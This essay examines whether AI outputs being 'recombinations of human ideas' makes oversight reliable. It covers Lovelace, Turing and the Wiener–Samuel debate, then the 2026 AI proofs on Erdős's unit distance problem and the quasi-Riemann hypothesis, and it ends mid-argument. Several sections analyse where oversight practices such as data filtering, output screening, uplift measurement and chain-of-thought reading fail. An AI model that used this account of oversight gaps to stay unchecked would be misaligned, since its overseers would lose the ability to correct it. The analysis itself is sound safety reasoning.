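# Can Oversight Assume That AI Outputs Are Recombinations of Human Ideas?

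## The claim that machines only recombine human ideas, and its link to control

The recombination claim is that everything an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces is only a rearrangement of ideas people already had. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published a version of it in 1843, in notes on a mechanical computer that nobody had built. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered her in 1950. People have argued about the claim on and off since then, mostly in debates over whether machines can think or deserve credit for what they produce.

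The claim also affects how people think about oversight, meaning the ways they check, limit and answer for what an AI system produces or does. If a machine can only put out what people put in, its overseers already know, in some sense, what to expect, and checking it looks manageable. That conclusion depends on whether they know enough to predict particular outputs. AI systems now produce new mathematics, including a result about unit distances in the plane, and calling such a result a rearrangement doesn't establish whether anyone could have predicted it.

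### Lovelace's sentence and Turing's answer

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine to carry out any calculation that a person could spell out on punched cards. The military engineer Luigi Menabrea described the design in French in 1842, and Ada Lovelace translated his description and added her own notes. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warns against "exaggerated ideas" about the machine, then writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She goes further, writing that the engine can follow analysis but can't anticipate any analytical truth, and that its role is to help people make available "what we are already acquainted with".

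The rest of the notes are much less strict than that statement, which on its own sounds like the recombination claim in its strongest form. Later in Note G, in the copy on Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, Lovelace predicts an "indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself", because people who rearrange their formulas to suit the machine will see the subject in a new light. In Note A to Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, she compares the design with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add. A person had to work out the opening numbers of the table by hand before the Difference Engine could be used. The Analytical Engine needed only the right sequence of operations, and Lovelace points out that nobody need ever have performed those operations before. She thought the engine could compose pieces of any complexity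 if someone could express the relations between musical notes in suitable terms.

So Lovelace accepted that the machine would deliver results no person had ever seen, but she denied that it could choose the method. The limit she sets in Note A, "our knowledge of the laws of analysis", is a limit on rules. The same note also says that a few fundamental relations lead to combinations "unlimited in variety and extent". People who quote the Note G sentence as proof that a computer's output must be familiar leave this out.

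Turing quoted the sentence in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) recounts how he turned it into the objection that a computer can never take anyone by surprise. He dismissed the objection because his own calculations were so hurried and incomplete that computers surprised him all the time. In a BBC broadcast a year later, he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that its makers hadn't anticipated.

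Delacroix objects that surprising someone is different from originating something. A rainbow can surprise people without having originated anything, and a friend's new theorem may be original without surprising anyone who knows the friend. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, where a prediction or a sum turns out wrong, from surprises that make people revise their understanding. The surprises Turing got from his hurried calculations were trivial. Delacroix argues that to originate something, an agent has to interpret a shared web of expectations and challenge it while staying intelligible to the people who hold it.

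The test case is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The rules of Go had always allowed the move, but no expert had anticipated its value, and it forced experts to rethink assumptions about strategy that nearly all of them shared. Delacroix concludes that the experts were the ones who originated something, when they saw what the move called into question, and that AlphaGo had only made available something within the established range of possible moves.

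Delacroix's account of originality seems better than Turing's, which would count a toddler as original whenever a parent failed to predict what the child did next. But Turing's criterion of surprise is more useful for oversight, because a supervisor needs to anticipate what a machine will do, or at least recognise it for what it is when it happens. Even if Delacroix is right that AlphaGo originated nothing, experts were still unprepared for its move.

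### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science* that May, was the first serious discussion of whether machines' lack of originality keeps them under human control. Wiener was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He rejected the view, which he attributed to the man in the street, that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He also rejected the conclusion he said people drew from this view, that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like.

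Wiener's argument doesn't require the machine to have any mysterious creativity. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he worried about how long this would take. A machine that works much faster than a person may finish its task before anybody understands how it did so, and human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

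Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. He describes the simplest game-playing machine as one that scores each possible move by a fixed formula, with set weights for factors such as mobility and pieces gained or lost, and plays the move with the highest score. An opponent soon learns its habits. A learning machine occasionally stops to review past games, works out which weighting of the same factors would have correlated best with winning, and continues with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it kept to one strategy throughout, but people who played against it reported originality in its tactics and even in its weights.

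The programmer supplied every factor in that program, and only the weight given to each one changed. The program beat him even though it was a nearly pure case of rearranging human ideas.

Wiener then argued that a switch for stopping a machine is no use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned nuclear war from war games could win on points while the country was destroyed. This last example was plausible at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that a president who had sent bombers had two or three hours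 to recall them, while the decision to fire missiles took minutes and could not be reversed.

The programmer who had lost at checkers was Arthur Samuel of IBM, and he replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. To him, thinking otherwise meant believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

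Four years later, Samuel explained the checkers defeats to a journalist at *Fortune*. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel held that the program used no information or technique beyond human reach. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Burck himself wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it.

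Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the program was inspired, but it concedes Wiener's point. If a person needs years to redo the analysis, they can't check it during the game, which was Wiener's complaint. The two men hardly disagreed about what the program did. Samuel was asking where its moves came from, and Wiener was asking whether anyone could understand them soon enough to act. Calling the moves a "logical consequence" doesn't help with the second question, since the logical consequences of a set of axioms include every theorem that nobody has proved yet.

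Samuel had a better argument, based on how machines are built. He thought people have to understand a skill before they can write the instructions for it, so human understanding, and with it human control, would always stay ahead of the machine. He allowed one apparent exception, in which someone builds a machine as complex as the brain and it acts independently. He put the chance of that at about the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. He added that the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, which would also make them better at controlling the result.

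That last assurance hasn't held up. Today's language models are artificial neural networks, which belong to the brain-inspired line of research that Samuel dismissed (Burck mentions an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron). An automatic training procedure sets the strengths of their connections, and engineers can run it without first understanding the skills it produces. Samuel still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, and pointed to all the good computers had done. Two decades without a disaster is some evidence for his view, but most of the programs in that period were written by people instruction by instruction, and his argument about understanding was sound for those.

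### The claim as people make it about language models

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing. Because everything the model starts from was written by people, the recombination claim is more natural here than it ever was for checkers. The claim's lasting slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the phrase was shorthand for a broad critique. It included the idea that models stitch together linguistic form without reference to meaning, but also covered the scale of the models, where their data came from and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do. Only later did people start using the slogan as a complete theory of what these systems are. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay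 in The American Scholar with a more Lovelacean spirit, argues that a computer can't think and is valuable for just that reason, since it preserves human thoughts in executable form.

The most careful recent case for suspicion is Mossel (2026), *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*. It builds on the established finding that the right prompts can extract passages of training text from a model word for word. Mossel expects the same to happen with ideas, so that a proof or a research direction comes back in fresh wording and without its author's name. The model keeps no record linking what it generates to the documents behind it. For Mossel, whether a lemma produced by a model is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depends on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate. Hardly anyone can check, because the major commercial developers keep their data closed, and even an open collection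 might contain the idea in another language or formulation. Meanwhile, the user reads in the model's output that a search found nothing and concludes that the result is new, so the original author gets no credit.

Mossel concludes that claims of machine reasoning currently fail Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement, because nobody outside the company can refute them. Developers and researchers could fix this by publishing the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model and the full transcript of the conversation that led to the discovery.

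This is a strong argument about the burden of proof, and people who announce AI discoveries should probably take it more seriously, but it doesn't show that the outputs are derivative. Because the data are closed, no one can confirm whether an output is new or copied. The argument is also weaker for famous problems, because specialists who have spent their careers on one would probably know of a published solution. And Mossel wants to test for something fairly narrow, since a proof with no near-duplicate anywhere could still consist entirely of steps that mathematicians know well.

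Lin defends models against the claim that they just memorize by saying that most outputs are "recombinations of patterns learned across many sources". Mossel uses nearly the same word in describing the unflattering account, on which models "reproduce, recombine, and re-emit" other people's work. The word can't be very informative if one writer uses it for an alternative to copying and the other for a form of copying. Lin adds that a bare model is often the wrong thing to ask about, because developers build models into larger systems. Some of these systems search through candidates with the help of an evaluator, a program or experiment that scores each candidate regardless of where it came from.

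### People recombine too

An old reply to the claim that machines only recombine human ideas is that human invention works the same way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, were making this reply by 1964. As Burck reports their view, a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes do the initial programming and everything after that depends on how the person absorbs and uses what life supplies. They could point to their Logic Theory Program of 1956, written with J. C. Shaw, which found its own proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic. At least one of those proofs was shorter and more elegant than the one in the book.

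Delacroix thinks Lovelace was right about machines, but agrees that creation out of nothing "is not the way we humans generate novelty". Originality always depends on what Delacroix, borrowing another scholar's phrase, calls the "unoriginal structures" that inform it. An artist who used no shared material would be unintelligible. For Delacroix, people differ from machines because they can interpret what they inherit and set out to change it.

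Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of what "new" can mean, dividing creativity into three kinds. The first combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares two things that nobody had compared before. The second explores what the rules of a style or game allow and finds a possibility that nobody had reached. Move 37 is a clear example. The third transforms what is possible by changing one of the rules, as geometers did when they dropped Euclid's parallel postulate. Delacroix draws on Boden for the idea that creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change existing conventions, and quotes Boden's remark that deeply surprising ideas are "often initially unintelligible", because they don't fit the accepted way of thinking.

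The recombination claim fits combination well. It fits exploration only if every point in a space counts as known once somebody has written down the rules, which would make every possible game of Go a known game. The claim starts to fail for transformation, although a defender can say that the geometers were negating an old axiom and that negation was not a new idea.

If people recombine ideas too, then it's unfair to dismiss a machine's output as unoriginal for being a recombination. But if anything, this reply should worry an overseer. It implies that every weapon, fraud and scientific revolution in history was also a recombination of things people already had, and contemporaries failed to foresee many of them.

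### Five things the claim can mean

People use the sentence "machines only recombine human ideas" to make at least five different claims, and each gives an overseer something different to rely on.

- Made of known parts: every element of the output existed before.
- Resembles known work: the output is close to some existing item, so a comparison would find the match.
- Limited by training data: what developers left out of the training data can't come out of the model.
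- Already available: a person could have got the same thing from existing sources at similar cost.
- Readable by experts: a competent person can follow the output, because its parts are familiar.

*Made of known parts* is the version people usually defend, and it's the easiest to defend, perhaps too easy. If the parts are letters, the claim is true of every book in English and therefore uninformative. If the parts are ideas, someone has to say where one idea stops and the next begins, and a defender can always divide them further until each piece looks old. Even if there's a sensible way to divide them and the claim is true, none of the other four versions follows from it.

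A combination can resemble things known to be safe and still be dangerous. For example, two medicines can each be on a list of safe products but be poisonous together. Someone who checks the mixture against the list will find both ingredients and no warning.

Removing an answer from the training data does not always stop a model from producing it. If a developer deletes every page on which the product of 37 and 43 appears, a model that has learned to multiply from other examples will still answer 1,591, because the digits and the method remain in the data.

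Availability fails for a different reason, which is that searching takes effort. A thief who knows all ten digits still has to find the right setting among the 100,000 on a five-dial lock. Anyone who tells the thief that setting provides something valuable, even though the thief already knew every digit in it.

A formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, can run to a million steps, each an inference taught in a first logic course. A logician could read and confirm any step and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Samuel was in a similar position with his own checkers program, even though he had picked its factors himself.

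An output can also fit one of the other readings but not another. A model might repeat, nearly word for word, an argument from an obscure thesis in a language the user can't read. The output closely resembles known work, but in practice the argument was not already available to this user. Because nobody can search the training data, the output may never be compared with the thesis.

A little arithmetic shows how far known parts are from a known list. Suppose a field contains 1,000 known ideas, and that a proof or a plan uses five of them. The number of ways to choose five from 1,000, ignoring order, is

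1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200,

or about 8.25 trillion. A reviewer who gave each combination one minute and worked 2,000 hours a year would get through 120,000 of them annually. Ten thousand such reviewers would need roughly 6,900 years. If the order of the ideas matters, as it generally does in a plan, there are 120 times as many cases.

The number of possible recombinations depends mostly on how many ideas go into each one. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, which one person could read through in a little over four years, but they make about 166 million sets of three. So a person who pictures recombination as putting two things together, as in most everyday examples, will badly underestimate how much it covers.

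Nearly all of the 8.25 trillion combinations are junk that nobody needs to read, but if one in a million is worth having, that leaves more than eight million, and someone has to identify them. A general rule might exclude whole classes of combinations without anyone listing them, or an evaluator might do the sorting. Oversight can work well this way, but its success then depends on the rule or the evaluator, and it would work just as well if some of the parts were new.

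Several current oversight practices depend on one of these readings. Developers who remove dangerous knowledge from training data, hoping the model will then lack it, rely on *limited by training data*. People who screen outputs by comparing them with existing works rely on *resembles known work*. Those who measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the system than with the sources they already had, find little danger only if *already available* is true. Anyone who judges a model by reading its plans or its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, relies on *readable by experts*. Laws that treat AI as a tool and a person as the author are closest to Samuel's view. They depend on *made of known parts* and on the further assumption that the person using the tool supplied whatever was new in the arrangement.

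## Two AI proofs that experts could take apart: unit distances and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved his guess at the answer. The proof is a good first test of the recombination claim because nine mathematicians checked which of its ideas had already been published. They found that nearly all had, but the result still surprised the people who knew the problem best.

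### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has about 2n (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős found that the grid can have many more if the unit is longer than the spacing between neighbours. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart. Since 5 = 1² + 2², each point well inside the grid has eight others at distance √5, the knight's moves in chess. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each has sixteen others at distance √65, and at distance √1,105 it has thirty-two. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into 1.

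These numbers are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, starting with 5, then 5 × 13, then 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but each is also larger than the last, and the grid has to grow to keep the neighbours inside it. Balancing the two effects gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

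Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid, meaning that none could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. He could prove only an upper bound of about n^(3/2) pairs, which follows because two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to n^(4/3) in 1984, which is still the best upper bound. Still, no one improved on the grid for decades, and later work showed that the conjecture holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Most people who worked on the problem were probably trying to prove Erdős right. He offered a prize, $500 by 1995, for either a proof or a disproof.

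### A fixed prime and a growing number system

The model's construction starts from another description of the grid, in which the point (a, b) is the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers. Among them 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and likewise 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. Each such prime offers a choice of two factors, so each one doubles the count.

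The Gaussian integers belong to one of the simplest number fields, systems that mathematicians build by adding roots of equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. A member a + bi needs two, a and b, so its field has degree two. In a field of high degree, one ordinary prime can split into many factors. Erdős had used more and larger primes in a single field, whereas the model kept the set of primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit.

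*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the announcement, gives a simplified version that uses a single prime, 101. In its fields of degree 2f, 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. If the construction may use a factor up to k times, there are k + 1 choices for each pair and so (k + 1)^f combinations. f can be arbitrarily large while the prime stays at 101.

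Many of these combinations don't correspond to an actual number, because unique factorisation usually fails in larger fields. The factors are then "ideals", collections of numbers that stand in for factors the field lacks. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, h, so at least (k + 1)^f ÷ h of the combinations must share a class. The ratio of any two combinations in the same class comes from an actual number. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of size exactly 1, which is a step of one unit in the plane.

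This only works if h is not too big, and h usually grows fast as the degree rises. So does the discriminant, which measures how thinly the integers of a field are spread. To limit this growth, the model used a 1960s result by Golod and Shafarevich, who showed that infinite class field towers exist. These are endless chains of ever larger fields in which the discriminant grows at most exponentially with the degree. In the simplified proof, h is at most r^(2f), where r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510. The number of combinations then only has to outgrow a known exponential, and a k of about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ is enough.

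The last step turns members of the field into points in the plane. Each member has f complex coordinates. The construction collects all the suitable members whose coordinates stay within a fixed size and plots one coordinate of each as a point. The fields are CM fields, in which a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves the plotted point by one unit and each unplotted coordinate by one unit too, so enough of the shifted points stay inside the collection. The number of points and the number of unit steps from a typical point both grow exponentially with f, so the number of steps is at least a fixed power of the number of points, a growth rate that Erdős's grid never achieves.

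The exponent in the simplified proof is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need around 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the extra factor to reach 2. The proof still refutes the conjecture, which allows no fixed excess over 1. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached n^1.014. With that exponent, the extra factor reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points. The excess of 0.014 is about a twenty-fourth of what the upper bound permits. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treated Sawin's choice of parameters as a computer search problem and improved the exponent again. Its author reports not being a specialist in algebraic number theory.

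### Old ingredients, new arrangement

Most of this was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues point out that Erdős's grid is the pigeonhole argument applied to the Gaussian integers. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had combined small splitting primes with the same kind of argument to study ideal classes, although they needed only one number of the right sort and the unit distance problem requires as many as possible. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the model used. Lenstra had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes, and others had used them to construct sphere packings.

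The model added the idea of letting the degree go to infinity in this problem, and two lemmas that connect the pieces. Lattices from fields of high degree are natural to try for codes and sphere packings, which involve high-dimensional spaces, but much odder to try for points in the plane.

The idea also looks bad to someone who approaches it sensibly. Sawin explains that an expert generalising Erdős's grid would first replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of one other suitable field, and let the region of points grow. The prime number theorem for that field then gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field the expert picked. Nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of field matters, so there's no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample in a varying family of fields, but kept the degree bounded. Tsimerman had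 thought of increasing the degree, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

So if the recombination claim means *made of known parts*, the proof fits it about as well as any major theorem could. The proof fits less well if the claim means *resembles known work*, because a search for the nearest published relatives would have turned up papers on ideal classes and coding theory, whose conclusions have nothing to do with distances in the plane. Mossel's suspicion of disguised copying isn't very plausible for such a famous problem. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Melanie Matchett Wood does complain that the model's paper doesn't cite closely related earlier ideas, but that is a question of credit.

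The mathematicians checked the proof and also simplified it. The model had used many ordinary primes, each to the first power, so it had to keep the tower infinite while controlling how all of them split. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime would do, which is easier. Victor Wang notes that the finished argument takes a few pages for a reader with one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. It is a best case of a proof that is *readable by experts*, and experts had to do some work to make it so.

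### How surprising was it?

The nine authors of the companion paper agree about the mathematics and differ over how much to make of it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, was less impressed on learning that the result was a counterexample, and less again on seeing that it generalised the original grid. In Bloom's view, people had missed it because one good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things at once:

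1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős kept saying it was true;
3. expect enough from other number fields to put long work into them;
4. know class field theory well enough to see that existing theory settles the question that comes out.

If one suitable mathematician in twenty met each of the four conditions, independently of the others, one in 160,000 would meet all four. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how mathematicians can be capable of finding a proof and still not find it for eighty years.

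Arul Shankar went furthest in the other direction, concluding that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. Shankar also called the proof very human. Daniel Litt grouped the problem with a few other famous ones that were solved by a short, clever argument, and suggested that specialists may have settled on a wrong belief or lacked ideas from a neighbouring field.

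Wood makes the best case for playing down the result. Wood believes the experts on the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had been brought together a month earlier to look for one, and had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's solution. But Wood adds that without the model's proof, there was no particular reason for anyone to look or to gather those experts.

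Wood is probably right on both counts, and the second matters more to whether the proof was *already available*. The imagined team consists of some of the best mathematicians in the world, and it is given the most valuable piece of information, that a counterexample exists and number theorists should look for it. An overseer who reasons that a model's output is harmless because experts could have produced it has to ask which experts, how much effort they would have needed, and who would have told them where to look.

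### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a machine might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky.

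In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers tries to turn this relief into something measurable. His research group at Cambridge studies what makes a problem difficult, and one of its informal suggestions is to ask for the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. The length of the hint, k, is in bits, and one can imagine a book of standard advice in which common suggestions have short codes. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying every possible one, so the difficulty is not k itself but something like

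2^k + t,

where t is the time it takes to complete the proof from the right hint.

If k = 20, the hint is shorter than three characters of ordinary text, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible hints. Suppose it takes an hour to check whether a hint is useful, and t is 500 hours. Given the right hint, an expert who works 2,000 hours a year finishes the proof in three months. Without it, the same expert may need 1,049,076 hours, or about 525 years. Ten thousand copies of a model, no faster or cleverer than the expert, would check all the hints in 105 hours and finish the proof within a month.

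The effect occurs only at intermediate values of k. At k = 10, a lone expert can try everything in about six months, so a machine has little advantage. At k = 40, even the ten thousand copies would need about 12,500 years. Between these values, there are proofs that a person could easily follow but would be very unlikely to find.

Gowers thinks the unit distance proof is in that range. His first hint is to look for a counterexample. This might take a single bit in the book of advice, but it gives more information to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. An expert who gave a counterexample one chance in 32 would learn five bits from it. A further generic hint leads the expert to generalise the grid. The most specific hint came from Sawin, who said it would have helped to be told to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, although that might not have reduced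 the rest to an exercise. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related Erdős problem would have needed a considerably longer one.

The model's chain of thought gives this some support. Shankar reports that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, and that it moved quickly through ideas from all over mathematics until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked out methodically. That looks like a search through hints. But anyone who writes the hints after reading the proof will tend to make them too short, because the dead ends no longer look tempting. Tsimerman warns in the same paper against declaring a finished proof obvious.

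For oversight, the formula implies that checking a finished proof can take far less work than predicting what a model will find. Anyone making that prediction also has to search, so the 2^k term applies to them, whereas checking the proof takes at most t and usually much less.

### A second system on the same route

Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) then tried the problem with their Google system, Colosseum. It runs many copies of a model in parallel, has some of them criticize the others' proposals, and carries the surviving ideas and objections into the next round. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that the system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. The draft arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's solution and sought an explicit exponent above 1.

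Lin and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery, but the run came after OpenAI published its proof. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up a proof, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended before May 2026, it can't have included the published proof, and the label is fair. They give no cutoff date, so the proof may have been in the data. Information could also have leaked more subtly through the people who chose the problem, since they knew by then that a model could solve it and what a good draft would look like.

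The training data explains a good deal, even on the most generous account. The papers on towers and splitting primes had been public for years, and Wang thinks the chain of thought shows that OpenAI's model probably used some of them. But the training data, at least for OpenAI's model, can't have contained the answer. This counts against *limited by training data*, at least where the data lacks only the finished result. If the Gemini run was uncontaminated, two companies' models reached the same result from the same public work.

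The method spread quickly once it was out. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Gowers had bet that solutions would soon appear that nobody could explain away as easier than expected. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and one of them was a far more serious test than the unit distance proof.

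The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, govern how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in the vertical strip between real parts 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which another AI proof settled in November, is that they all lie on the strip's center line, at real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as described in *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is weaker. It requires only that some fixed vertical line to the left of the strip's right edge have no zeros to its right. Before October, nobody could prove this for any such line. Mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region along the edge whose width shrinks to zero.

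*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 199-page manuscript, which puts the line at 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetric about the middle, this rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. It also limits the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, and the estimate is off by at most about 10²¹. The full hypothesis would reduce that limit to about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one, which would make the result more important than these figures suggest.

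The proof is about cancellation. The Möbius function assigns +1 to a number with an even number of prime factors, all different, −1 to a number with an odd number of them, and 0 to a number that some prime divides twice. The better the +1s and −1s cancel in a running total, the further the zeros must stay from the right-hand edge. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of devices in OpenAI's manuscripts, lays out how the model got at the cancellation:

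- It weighted the Möbius sum with sextic residue symbols, which record how one number relates to sixth powers modulo another.
- It applied Poisson summation, a standard way of trading one sum for a sum over frequencies, and the Möbius signs merged with other factors into cubic Gauss sums.
- These sums have a hidden symmetry that Kubota and Patterson had worked out by 1977. The symmetry carried the problem over to a quadratic family, where mathematicians already knew that the terms cancel well on average.

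A later proof, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026), makes the underlying logic easier to see. It estimates one large sum in two ways. The first estimate shows that the sum is small. The second splits the sum into a negligible part and a main part that would have to be large if zeta had a zero too far to the right, so no such zero exists. Ji supplied the idea, and a GPT model produced the first proof. The argument works over the Gaussian integers, the same system as Erdős's grid. It is shorter than the earlier proof and meant to be more readable, but it rules out zeros only to the right of 599/600, a weaker result than the earlier 7/8.

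The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a result like this would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Those ideas include tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn calls it "unexpected" to see them there. Few people could have been better placed to anticipate the proof than Dunn and Radziwiłł, but they seem not to have expected it.

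Opinions about its originality vary widely. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues quote a description of its originality as "nothing much", and add that the manuscript proves a new sieve and presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. These opinions don't really conflict, because a Fields Medal would reward what the theorem does for number theory, while "nothing much" describes the parts of the proof.

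Xie grades the central device "combination as architecture, leaning new". The survey sorted devices into new, new combination, incremental and unclear, using an AI reading of each set of papers and a literature search. Xie treats the grades as provisional, and coverage of the literature was uneven. Xie counts a device as new if the search found no precedent for it "even though its parts are classical", so even a device graded new can be made of known parts.

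Wood had cautioned in May that one success doesn't show how often a model produces false proofs. For the October release, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems. It settled 372, some only in special cases, which is a success rate of around 9 per cent. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing time. The quasi-Riemann proof didn't come out of the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed much more computing. In Gowers's terms, its t must be large, whatever its k.

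Specialists needed weeks of joint work to read this proof, and other mathematicians began building on it straight away. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reworked the argument to push the line below 7/8. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumed the 7/8 result to lower the upper bound on a related constant from 0.2 to 0.13963, without examining the proof or its computer-checked version. This is legitimate because the paper states its assumption openly, but it shows that a result experts can read can still go into use before most of its users have read it.

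### New abstractions or new compositions

Both proofs are compositions of existing ideas. Aenugu (2026) says in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that it is still an open question whether models can also form new abstractions, as mathematicians once did with groups and logarithms. In the most direct test Aenugu cites, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake found that a GPT-2 model trained on language couldn't create the concept of zero by itself but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 is a small system from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about anything built in 2026.

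Aenugu also has a theory of why machines might lag here. People invent abstractions because they get stuck. John Napier found long multiplication so tedious that he devised logarithms to avoid it. On this account a new abstraction is worth having when

cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < cost of solving the problem without it.

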